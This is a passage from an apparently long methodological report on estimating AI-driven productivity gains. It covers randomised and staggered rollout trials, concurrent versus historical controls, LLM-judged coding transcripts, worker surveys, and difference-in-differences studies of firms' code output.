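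*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes another design, which reuses results from earlier trials, and sets out the technical conditions it requires. Suppose a hospital has tested one model for reading scans, and a new model gives the same reading for 90 of every 100 patients. If doctors would have treated those 90 the same way, the hospital already knows their outcomes and needs new patients only for cases where the models disagree. The design would barely reduce the number of new sessions needed in a trial of coding agents, because two agents hardly ever produce the same session.

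The case for an AI platform trial therefore rests on an analogy with medicine, but the two settings differ. RECOVERY's patients usually joined once, whereas panel members would return and learn from taking part. The 2020 dexamethasone result is also still useful because the drug has not changed, while an AI platform would have to keep paying for new results as the old ones became outdated.

### Controls from an earlier period

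A trial that runs for years accumulates a lot of old control data, but using it can distort estimates of a new tool's effect. Suppose tasks with the reference tool took 10 hours on average last quarter and 9 hours this quarter, and tasks with a new tool take 7.2 hours. Compared with this quarter's controls, the new tool saves 20% of the time (1 − 7.2 ÷ 9). Compared with last quarter's, it appears to save 28% (1 − 7.2 ÷ 10), and pooling equal numbers of old and new control tasks gives about 24%.

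Only the 20% comes from a fair comparison, because only this quarter's controls worked under the same conditions as the people with the new tool. The reference tasks may have become quicker because the panel had more practice or because a busy season had ended. Whatever the reason, a new tool identical to the reference tool would also have taken 9 hours and appeared to save 10% against the old controls. The old controls can also make a saving look too small. If this quarter's tasks were harder and took 12 hours with the reference tool, a new tool that saved 20% would take 9.6 hours and appear to save only 4%.

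COVID-19 treatment changed in the same way. Glasziou and colleagues report that, across 720 hospitals and other sites, doctors gave corticosteroids to about 25–30% of patients on oxygen early in the pandemic and about 70% by May 2021. "Usual care" therefore meant something different in each period. *Study‐design in pandemics* reports that RECOVERY's analysis plan used only concurrent controls, meaning patients who could have received the new treatment at the time but were randomly assigned not to.

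Concurrent controls can still mislead if researchers change the odds of assignment during the trial and then pool the results from all periods. Some platform trials gradually assign more participants to whichever arm is doing better. Suppose two tools are equally good, and tasks take 10 hours with either tool in the first month and 8 in the second. Each tool gets 50 tasks in the first month, but in the second the new tool gets 80 and the old one 20. The overall averages are 8.8 hours for the new tool and 9.4 for the old one, so the new tool appears to cut the time by 7%. Comparing the tools within each month before combining the results removes this error.

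Old controls can contribute something if another tool was in the trial throughout. Call the reference tool A, the tool present in both quarters B, and the newcomer C. The change in B's times shows how conditions changed, so researchers can use it to update A's old result:

$$\hat{A}_{2} = \bar{A}_{1} + (\bar{B}_{2} - \bar{B}_{1}),$$

where each bar is an average log time and the subscripts are quarters. With $n$ tasks for every tool in every quarter, this estimate has a variance of $3\sigma^2/n$, three times that of simply measuring A in the second quarter. Combining the two estimates in the best proportions reduces the variance of the comparison between A and C from $2\sigma^2/n$ to $1.75\sigma^2/n$, so the confidence interval becomes only about 6% narrower. In return, the researchers must assume that conditions changed equally for A and B. This could easily be false if people were still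 learning to use B. For so small a gain, it is usually better to leave the old controls out.

This limits how much a platform can save. If new tools arrive one after another, each needs control tasks from its own period, and the 480-task example above applies only to tools that run at the same time. The old tool also has to stay in the trial for a while after its successor arrives, so its provider has to keep it available.

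### Random rollouts inside companies

A company that is about to introduce a new tool can run a similar trial on its own staff. Paskov and colleagues interviewed an expert who considered phased rollouts an underused opportunity, because companies often can't give a new technology to everybody at once. The company already pays for the licences and salaries, and its staff are the people whose work it wants to know about. If the company chooses at random who gets the tool first, those still waiting are a concurrent control group.

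The company would have to agree to follow the draw even when an important team wants early access, record who had which tool and when, and avoid introducing other changes for the same teams at the same time. Researchers also need data from before the rollout and the right to publish a disappointing result. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a contract can secure publication rights, but getting such a contract depends on the researchers' bargaining power.

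Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company ran early experiments of this kind, giving some of their developers a coding assistant. On average, developers completed about 26% more tasks with the assistant than without it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2*. If the tasks stayed the same size and the developers worked the same hours, each task took about 21% less time (1 − 1 ÷ 1.26).

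These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The Decoder notes that many such studies used less capable models than those available by early 2026, when developers had Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.6. METR's pilot has since used Opus 4.6 as the older model in a comparison with Fable 5, and people with Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast. The design of the experiments is still much more useful than the result, because a company could reuse it for each new release.

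The Decoder also describes a six-month randomised study by Microsoft and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), with 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 companies. Few independent teams could recruit on this scale. In the second half of the study, active users spent about two hours less on email each week, but the researchers found no clear sign that the time went into other work. Because the figure covers only active users, a company can't assume that every licence will save two hours. If 40% of licensed staff used a tool and each saved two hours a week, the average saving per licence would be 0.8 hours.

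### What spoils a rollout

Colleagues share what they learn and review each other's work, so giving an AI tool to some of them can change how long tasks take for those still waiting for it. Suppose a task takes 10 hours without the tool and 8 with it, a saving of 20%. If the people waiting borrow scripts that their colleagues wrote with AI, their tasks may take only 9 hours, and the measured saving falls to 11%. If they instead spend more time reviewing their colleagues' extra code and their tasks take 10.5 hours, the measured saving rises to 24%. These are spillovers, which Paskov and colleagues distinguish from contamination, where people in the control group use a forbidden tool themselves. The experts they interviewed suggested blocking websites and offering an amnesty at the end, so that people could admit to breaking the rules and researchers could exclude their data.

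Assigning whole teams reduces spillovers between close colleagues. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of assignment to the way people influence one another. The cost is a loss of precision, because members of a team tend to have similar results. The required number of people grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the size of each team and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in results that lies between teams. For teams of ten and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the trial needs almost twice as many people. Teams that exchange code every day may still affect each other, and it would be safer to assign them together.

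Some designs switch each person back and forth between having a tool and not having it. This is more precise than keeping each person in one condition, but the first condition can affect results in the second, which is called carry-over. Suppose again that a task takes 10 hours without AI and 8 with it, but only 9 hours without AI for people who have just had it, because they kept some useful scripts. Half of the participants start with AI and half without. The average is 8 hours with AI and 9.5 without, so the measured saving is 16% instead of 20%. If people instead get out of practice while using AI and need 11 hours after losing it, the measured saving is 24%.

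Drug trials often leave a gap between treatments so that the first drug can leave the body, but a gap won't erase what people have learned or the scripts they have kept. Researchers can instead compare the groups in the first period only, before anyone has switched, which gives the correct 20% here but discards half of the data. They can also check whether the results without AI depend on which condition came first. A standing panel that rotates between tools has the same problem, though the effect is probably smaller when both conditions include AI and people use similar programs.

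Managers can bias the results more than either. Suppose the teams a manager picks to go first already finish tasks in 8 hours, while the others need 10. A tool that saves 10% brings the first group down to 7.2 hours, so a simple comparison shows a saving of 28%. Adjusting for earlier results would correct this if each group would otherwise have kept its earlier speed, but a manager may pick teams because they are about to start easier projects. The better solution is to let managers exempt teams first and then draw the order of the rest at random. The result would then apply only to the teams in the draw.

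Randomizing the order of a staggered rollout does not solve every problem, because teams that already have the tool may still be getting better at using it. The table shows how many hours three otherwise identical teams need for a standard batch of work.

| Team | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, access from month 2 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| B, access from month 3 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
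| C, no access yet | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Between months 2 and 3, team B's time falls by 10 hours. Team A's time falls by the same amount because the team is still learning. An analyst who uses A as the control for B would conclude that the tool has no effect. Team C is the right control because it shows what would have happened without the tool.

When the last team gets access, nobody is left to act as a control. To keep measuring, the company could draw a new random order for each later release, so that some teams get the new model a few weeks before others. It could then estimate how much each release improves on the previous tool, and nobody would have to work without AI. The delay would have to be long enough for teams to adjust to the new model and finish a reasonable number of tasks, but short enough that managers kept to the random order.

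### Faster tests in education

Alicea and McCormick propose building evidence on AI in schools in stages, using quicker and smaller experiments. They argue that leaders choosing tools now can't wait years for a study of a version that no longer exists. They also say that only one in five education technology products in classrooms has any evidence of improving teaching or learning. They would first test whether a tool changes what teachers do, and later how it affects students.

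One of their examples is an AI coaching tool for teachers from Teaching Lab, an education organisation. An ongoing A/B test gives some teachers the standard version and others a version that emphasises student-centred instruction. The tool records its conversations with teachers, so researchers can see how teachers respond without visiting classrooms. When a new model arrives, the developer can test it against the old one in the same way.

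A/B tests are a good way to improve a product, but they don't compare using it with not using it. Suppose students average 60 points on a test when their teachers don't have the tool, 57 with version A and 59 with version B. An A/B test would correctly show that B is better than A, and the developer would adopt B, although students would do better without either. If the A/B test measures only how teachers respond to the coaching, it may not detect the two-point difference between versions, because teachers could follow more of the tool's suggestions without their students learning more.

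The other quick methods Alicea and McCormick recommend, such as repeated rounds of feedback and refinement, don't necessarily involve random assignment. Without it, they have the same problem as comparisons with earlier controls. If teachers do better after the third round than the first, the tool may have improved, or the teachers may have had more practice.

Alicea and McCormick say that early-stage research is the foundation for randomised trials, not a substitute for them. But by the time a trial is due, so many schools may have bought the product that few are left to act as controls. A developer could guard against this by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of schools on a waiting list while it runs its A/B tests. If each school waited one school year before another took its place, the developer would always have some concurrent controls, and no school would go without the tool for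 long.

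## Estimating time saved from AI session transcripts and surveys

The trials described above require people to accept random assignment, and even a standing panel of 60 developers takes about a month to detect a 20% difference. Transcripts and surveys can produce an estimate within days. Coding agents already save a transcript of every session, and a survey requires little besides the respondents' time. But neither method has a control group, so the estimate can be no more accurate than a guess at how long the same work would have taken without AI. A language model usually makes that guess for transcripts, and the workers make it themselves in surveys.

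### From transcript to time savings factor

Amy Deng at METR built a prototype using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, Deng calculated a time savings factor,

$$F = \frac{\text{estimated time the day's tasks would have taken without AI}}{\text{time the person spent on them with AI}},$$

so a factor of 4 means that four hours of work took one hour. The calculation has four steps:

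1. GPT-4o compresses each transcript by summarising what the agent did between the user's messages. The code changes stay in.
2. GPT-5, the judge, reads the compressed transcript, works out which requests succeeded, and estimates how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful part by hand.
3. A program divides the day into 10-minute windows and counts those in which the user typed at least one message. A window counts once, even if the user typed in three sessions during it.
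4. The day's total from step 2, divided by the total from step 3, is the factor.

Most of the judge's instructions are about what to leave out. Work that the user rejected or abandoned counts as zero minutes, and so does setting up the agents. The judge should also ignore trivial bugs that the agent introduced and then fixed. Otherwise, an agent that made mistakes and repaired them would seem to save more time than one that wrote correct code the first time.

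The window count is a rough measure of working time. Suppose an engineer types messages at 9:02, 9:05 and 9:31, and reads the agent's code in between. The program counts two windows, or 20 minutes, although she worked for about 30. If the judge estimates 80 minutes without AI, the factor is 4 instead of 2.7. The count can also be too high, since a single message sent on the way into a meeting counts as ten minutes.

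| Staff member | Time savings factor | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Main agents running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 11.3 | 2.3 |
| B | 6.3 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| C | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| D | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| E | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| F | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Including the uncertainty from day-to-day variation, the factors range from about 1.5 to about 13. Multiplying A's factor by A's hours gives roughly 130 hours of unaided work per day, which nobody would have attempted by hand.

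A runs more agents in parallel than the others, often with more than ten terminal sessions open, and writes detailed plans so that agents can work alone for an hour or more. Across all seven people, days with more agents running tended to have higher factors. This suggests that METR's trials, in which developers were meant to do one task at a time, could miss part of AI's benefit. It doesn't show that running more agents saves more time, because the extra tasks may be less valuable. A's way of working was still unusual outside AI companies months later. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined one week's use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in June 2026. About 67% of users with business accounts never had two agents working at once that week, compared with 11% of users at OpenAI.

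### How good the judge's guesses are

Deng compared the judge's estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated eight more from the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge's figure was typically within a factor of 2 to 3 of the human's, with some larger misses. The correlation on the log scale was 0.83.

That correlation measures agreement between two sets of guesses, because nobody did the tasks by hand. If people and models both underestimate how quickly an expert works, this check won't detect it. Anthropic ran a harder test on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their actual hours in JIRA, a program for tracking work. The developers' own advance estimates had a log correlation of 0.67 with the hours worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates, based only on each task's title and description, had a correlation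 of 0.46. Deng's judge had much more information, including the code, so it may well do better, but the 0.83 doesn't show that it predicts actual hours better than the developers did.

In the same test, Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, which would also distort a trend. Suppose the estimates are 40 minutes for a 20-minute task and 2 hours for a 4-hour task. If people move from the first kind of task to the second, their tasks become 12 times as long, but the estimates only triple.

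Rewording the question makes little difference to models' time estimates. Anthropic tried several versions of its prompt on 1,800 conversations, and the answers from different versions had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. In *AgentTime* (2026), replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed the estimates by about 3%. This stability is useful for following a trend, but the estimates can still be consistently wrong.

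### Why the factor is a soft upper bound

Deng calls the factor a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive a person is with AI. One reason is that the judge's estimates were usually higher than the humans' in the 34 comparisons. The judge also tends to treat a task as successful when the user quits without complaining. It reads each transcript separately, so it can count the same work twice if the user discards one session's result and starts again. Its estimates are also based on a general software engineer, while METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would finish sooner. When Deng asked several of them at the end of the day how much faster Claude Code had made them, every answer was below the calculated factor.

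Task substitution also inflates the factor. For the eight transcripts that one person estimated from pull requests and issues, 3.5 of the 8 pull requests were work the staff member wouldn't have done without AI. That work made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time. In an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, 27% of the work done with Claude wouldn't have been done otherwise. If 47% of the hours behind a factor of 4 went into work of no value, the factor would fall to about 2.1. The work presumably has some value, so the right factor is between 2.1 and 4.

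The factor also covers only the hours a person spends with the agent. Suppose a researcher codes with Claude Code for 4 hours at a factor of 4 and spends another 4 hours in meetings, where AI makes no difference. The whole day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall figure is

$$\frac{4 \times 4 + 4 \times 1}{8} = 2.5.$$

This is uplift on new tasks. If she also spent half of each day coding before she had AI, those 4 hours of coding now take 1 hour, and the old day's work takes 5 hours instead of 8. Her uplift on old tasks is therefore only 1.6, though a headline could describe her as working four times as fast.

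The bound can be exceeded because AI may help more with work outside the transcripts than with work in them. If two of the four meeting hours were instead spent writing with a chatbot at a factor of 12, the day's figure would be (16 + 24 + 2) ÷ 8, or about 5.3. Deng doubts that this applied to anyone in the study.

### Anthropic's estimates and the step to the whole economy

In 2025, Anthropic applied the same idea to 100,000 Claude.ai conversations, covering legal work, teaching, management and many other fields as well as software. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken people 1.4 hours on average without AI, and that using Claude cut that by about 80%, a time savings factor of 5. Claude estimated both the time without AI and the time with it, whereas Deng calculated the time with AI from message times.

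Anthropic's figure excludes time people spent on the task after the conversation. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes in the chat window but needs another 20 minutes of checking and correcting, the saving is 58%, not 80%. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings, from 14% to 56%, and in one case a loss, though those trials used older models.

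Anthropic then calculated what savings of this size would do to the American economy if everyone adopted AI over ten years. It matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do, and weighted each task by its share of working time and wages. The result was 1.8% of extra labour productivity growth per year, which would double the recent rate. METR condenses the calculation to one line. People regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work by wages, and each of these becomes five times as fast, so productivity rises by about

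$$0.11 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.18,$$

which is 1.8% a year over ten years.

METR objects that an O*NET task is a group of tasks, and that people bring Claude the ones it does well. Suppose an office worker spends 10 hours a week writing memos. Nine of those hours go to memos that require her to find things out from colleagues first. The remaining hour goes to a memo based on documents she already has, and Claude cuts that to 12 minutes. She saves 48 minutes a week, or 8% of her memo-writing time. But all of her conversations with Claude show an 80% saving, and applying that figure to the whole group of tasks gives an estimate of 8 hours saved. She might even use the 48 minutes to write four more easy memos. She would then spend as many hours on memos as before, and the extra memos might be worth very little. METR concludes that an arbitrarily large speed-up on the observed tasks is compatible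 with an arbitrarily small gain in value.

This objection matters less when the 80% figure is used only to describe what happens inside conversations. Anthropic could repeat the estimate every few months to see whether people were bringing Claude longer tasks or finishing them faster. Extending the estimate to the whole economy would require knowing how AI affects the work people don't bring to Claude, which can't be learned from more conversations.

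### Epoch AI's study of Codex engineers

Outsiders can rarely get transcripts from an AI company. Epoch AI instead used public pull requests from 41 core contributors to the repository where OpenAI develops Codex. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce each merged change without AI, and Epoch AI took the middle estimate. It divided those hours evenly among the days on which the contributor had saved work on the change, then added up each person's hours for each day.

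There is no record of hours worked, so Epoch AI doesn't calculate a time savings factor. Instead, it checks whether someone's output for one day would have taken more than 24 hours by hand. If so, the person can't have produced it that day without help.

| Quarter | Days on which a contributor was active | Share at 12 hours or more | Share at 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
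| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The fourfold rise in Epoch AI's headline is from the first figure in the last column to the last. From the summer of 2025, the rise is nearly twelvefold. The first quarter's 2.0% represents only two days, so neither multiple deserves much weight. The jump at the start of 2026 is based on far more days and is much harder to attribute to chance.

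The three judges ranked the pull requests in almost the same order, with log correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimate were 2.5 times too high, a day's work estimated at 24 hours would really represent 9.6 hours, which an engineer could do by hand. Longer reasoning didn't settle how large the estimates should be. On 20 pull requests, it changed the typical estimate by about 10%, and adding the full code and file-reading tools made almost no further difference.

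Splitting the hours by day adds another error. An engineer who works on a change all week but saves it only on Friday appears to have done the whole week's work that day. Epoch AI had no records to check this against. Much like Deng, it treats the totals as an upper limit on time saved, because the engineers would have built less or built something different without AI.

### METR's survey of technical workers

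Researchers can use a survey to ask about work that leaves no transcript, and to ask directly about value. METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent estimated that AI multiplied their speed by 3 and the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. For one of the three value questions, METR also asked respondents to recall March 2025 and forecast March 2027. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026, and 2.5 times for March 2027.

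METR found its respondents through GitHub, university directories, social media and its own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, so selection effects could be large. For example, if one person in ten were an AI enthusiast, and enthusiasts were three times as likely to answer, they would make up a quarter of the sample. METR paid about 70% of its participants, which may have brought in some people with no strong views about AI.

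METR asked the three value questions partly to check whether respondents' answers were consistent. It asked how many months respondents would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answers two months to the first question should answer about half to the third. The answers were moderately correlated, but they didn't match as closely as METR had intended. METR removed 10 of the original 359 respondents for giving many contradictory or impossible answers, such as working hours that added up to far more than 100%. Only about a third of respondents had no flagged answers.

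Consistent answers can still be wrong, so METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR's tentative explanation is that they know about its earlier finding that developers misjudged AI's effect, and so lowered their answers towards the truth. They may instead have lowered them too far, or AI may help less with their work. If METR's explanation is right, publishing a trial's result can change what people say in later surveys, even if their work hasn't changed.

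The wording of a survey question can matter as much as who answers it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the median answer in an internal poll of 130 Anthropic research staff was about four times as much output with AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about the question. "Four times" could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. It could also mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, which is a much stronger claim. The essay estimates the second quantity at about 1.55, with low confidence. Kwa, working from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce, estimates that coding agents multiply researchers' output by about 2.5. These estimates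 are also rough, but they show that a reported "4x" is hard to interpret without knowing the question.

METR recommends carefully defining the quantity being estimated and surveying managers or productivity researchers as well as workers. Managers may be better able to judge what the output is worth, but a manager who has just approved a large AI budget has a reason to overestimate the benefits.

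### Asking the same people again

METR would like to repeat its survey with the same participants. The simplest benefit is that a change in the median could no longer come from a change in who answered. Personal bias also matters less. If person $i$ reports $r_{i,t} = b_i u_{i,t}$ at time $t$, where $u_{i,t}$ is the true uplift and $b_i$ is that person's habitual exaggeration, then

$$\frac{r_{i,2}}{r_{i,1}} = \frac{u_{i,2}}{u_{i,1}}$$

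as long as $b_i$ stays the same. Someone who always exaggerates by half would report 1.8 and later 2.25 when the true values were 1.2 and 1.5. Both pairs show a 25% rise.

Repeating the survey would also test answers that nobody can check now. In March 2027, METR could compare each person's report with the forecast they made a year earlier. If people who expected to go from 2 to 2.5 still report 2, either progress was slower than they expected or they have become stricter judges of it. METR could partly separate these explanations by asking people to recall their March 2026 value before showing them their original answer. Suppose someone who answered 2 in 2026 remembers it in 2027 as 1.5 and reports a current value of 2.2. AI's benefit would have grown by 10% from her original answer but by 47% from the value she remembers. A gap like that would suggest that her scale has shifted, and it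 would cast doubt on the 1.3 that respondents recalled for March 2025.

People who expect their earlier and later answers to be compared have a reason to think harder about them. They may also repeat what they said before, so agreement over time isn't evidence that their first answers were right.

Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of up to 20 sessions per user. The survey asked what share of their work AI could do, not how much time they had saved. A later round could ask about time saved, and researchers could compare each answer with a time savings factor from the same person's sessions. If reported savings rose while the factor stayed flat, researchers would know that something other than the recorded sessions caused the change.

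### Why an old error can't correct a new answer

In METR's first trial, developers believed that AI had cut their completion time by 20%, when the measured change was a 19% increase. If that error is used to correct new survey answers, such as the survey's median answer of 3 times as fast, the corrected figure depends on how the error is expressed.

| Form of the old error | Size in the first trial | "3 times as fast" becomes |
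|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of completion time | 39 points | 1.4 times |
| Ratio of measured to believed time | 1.19 ÷ 0.80 = 1.49 | 2.0 times |
| Difference in speed | 1.25 − 0.84 = 0.41 | 2.6 times |

All three corrections turn the developers' old answer into the trial's result, so the trial can't be used to choose between them. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. The trial's interval was +2% to +39%, so the gap could have been anywhere from 22 to 59 points, and the first correction would give anything from 1.8 down to 1.1.

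There is also little reason to expect the survey respondents to make the same error as the developers in the trial. The trial timed 16 open-source developers on single tasks, while the survey included academics and managers who were thinking about months of work with agents. Some respondents had probably read about the trial and already lowered their answers, in which case a correction would adjust for the same error twice.

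### Keeping a series comparable

Because there is no reliable way to correct the level of these estimates, these methods are best used between trials to detect a change of direction or a large shift. Even then, the way the estimates are made has to stay the same. If a team replaces its judge with a model whose estimates are 2.5 times lower, the time savings factor falls by 60% even if the work hasn't changed. The team should keep a fixed set of old transcripts, have both judges score them, and use the difference to put the old and new estimates on the same scale. It should also keep the prompt, the people and the coverage of tools the same, or report separately for the people and tools that haven't changed.

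The average factor on work with AI can fall even as the overall benefit rises. Suppose the researcher with 4 hours at a factor of 4 and 4 hours without AI later starts using it for two of those remaining hours, at a factor of 2. Her average factor on work with AI falls from 4 to 3.3, because the new uses gain less, while the figure for the whole day rises from 2.5 to 2.75. From the transcripts alone, AI would appear to have become less helpful. A short daily note of hours worked without AI would prevent this mistake.

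Measures of whether something happened at least once need similar care. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task estimated at more than eight human hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Heavier use can account for part of such a rise. If 1% of requests are for tasks that long, someone who makes 10 requests has about a 10% chance of including one, and someone who makes 100 has about a 63% chance. The measure also counts every task people tried to delegate, whether or not the agent succeeded.

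With these precautions, if the estimated factor rose from 4 one quarter to 12 the next, with the same staff and the same judge, something about the work would almost certainly have changed, and it would be worth paying for a trial to find out how much of the change was real uplift. A rise from 4 to 4.5 could come from a few unusually large tasks. A rise in a survey median from 2 to 2.2 could also be noise, especially if different people answered.

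## Tracking output through work records

Software teams leave records of almost everything they produce. Version-control systems store every commit (code changes saved with a date and an author) and every pull request, including how long its review took. Ticketing systems such as Jira record when a team finishes each piece of planned work, and projects publish numbered releases. A researcher with access to these records doesn't have to recruit anyone and can look back to the years before AI tools. Unlike session transcripts, the records also cover work that people did without an agent.

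Work records can show that output rose after people started using AI, but not how much it would have risen without it. Because people and firms weren't randomly assigned to use AI, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it from those that hadn't adopted it yet.

### Difference-in-differences

People who adopt AI tools often differ from those who don't, even before they adopt. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company. Before they adopted AI, the early adopters were already opening more pull requests than their colleagues, by nearly two standard deviations, so comparing users with non-users would have counted that gap as an effect of AI.

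The method called difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. Suppose three firms have the following numbers of pull requests per developer per month.

| Firm | Winter | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, adopts AI at the start of spring | 20 | 26 | 28 |
| B, adopts AI at the start of summer | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| C, doesn't adopt | 14 | 16 | 17 |

1. From winter to spring, firm A rises by 6.
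2. Firms B and C, which don't have AI yet, each rise by 2.
3. The estimated effect at firm A is therefore 6 − 2 = 4.
4. From spring to summer, firm B rises by 5 and firm C by 1, so the estimated effect at firm B is also 4.

The design is "staggered" because the firms adopt at different times. As in a staggered random rollout, firm A is a bad control for firm B in summer because A's own gain is still growing. Using A as the control would give an estimated effect of 3.

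The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that adopters would have changed by as much as the others if they hadn't adopted. If firm A had just started on a new product and would have reached 24 in spring without AI, the true effect is 2. Researchers usually check whether adopters and non-adopters moved together in the months before adoption. This check can't reveal a change that starts at the same time as adoption, such as when a developer installs an agent because a big project begins that week.

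### Chen and Stratton's 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, applied this design to 718 firms. Their data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and included about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. They argue that firms adopted at different times largely because security checks, legal approval and pilots took longer at some than others, for reasons unrelated to the firms' growth. This is plausible. A firm with slow procurement may also be slow at writing software, but that would bias the result only if its output was growing at a different rate.

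They estimated separate effects for assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, and for agents.

| Output | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished tickets and projects | No significant change | No significant change |

A ticket counts as finished once the code is in use. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished work, so output may have grown by 5% or 10%, but not by as much as the code. Tickets could also have become bigger, which would hide a rise in output. Chen and Stratton therefore trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each ticket, and found no change in the average predicted time. They also found no significant change in employment, although a fall of up to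 13.8% remains possible for engineers.

Code review seems to have held back the extra code. According to the news site Infobae, the study found that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49% after firms adopted agents. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled, comments per pull request rose by 35%, and the share of staff who reviewed code rose by 14%. If 23% more pull requests each stay open 49% longer, about 83% more are open at any one time (1.23 × 1.49).

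These estimates measure the effect of a firm adopting AI tools, not of an individual developer using them. In an earlier analysis of Jellyfish data, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from when a firm began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor, regardless of which developers used it. If only 60% of a firm's developers used agents, and all its developers had started with the same output, a 23% rise for the firm would mean a rise of about 38% for each user.

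Researchers can also rerun such a study as records accumulate. According to Jellyfish, a preliminary version with 100,000 engineers at 500 companies found that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. The August 2026 version found that agents' code needed more corrections in review. The two findings may come from different measures or tools, but the later one didn't require a new experiment.

### From lines of code to releases

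Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. They used Microsoft's records of Copilot use and traces in public projects, such as a settings file that Claude Code reads, to identify which developers had adopted AI tools.

The researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users could have been using AI privately, and the real non-users might have been unusually inactive. Controls from an earlier period can mislead, but the researchers measured each developer's change from their own previous level. This cancels out a general difference between the two years unless activity was also growing at a different rate.

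People often try a new tool when they are about to be busy, which would inflate its apparent effect. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Commits rose sharply after people subscribed to GitHub Pro or started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, but most of the rise soon disappeared. After about half a year, the effect was close to zero for GitHub Pro and 23% for Docker, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside the developer. Even if the whole Docker effect came from busy periods, most of the agents' effect would remain.

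| Output, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

When the researchers also counted agents that work unsupervised, all three generations of tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. They attribute the difference to human work at each later stage, such as review, that AI didn't speed up as much.

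The percentages are averages across developers, so people who produce little have a large influence on the result. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. With agents that work alongside the developer, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter.

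The release figure is less certain than the others. It covers only people who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, and the effect was 29% for Claude Code but close to zero for Copilot's agent and Codex. Counting releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains. A project that publishes a release every month may keep doing so while adding twice as many features.

App store data make it less likely that counting releases misses a large gain for users. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month before the increase in 2025, and about 100,000 came out in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Many of the new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

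### A company with a target

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied publicly asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 and logs of when each developer used Cursor or Claude Code.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Estimates of how much of the increase came from AI depend on the method used.

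| Estimate | Pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| April 2026 compared with early 2025 | 2.09 times |
| Average effect of adoption, with one adjustment for the period after the target | 1.42 times |
| The same, comparing developers within each calendar month | 1.22 times |
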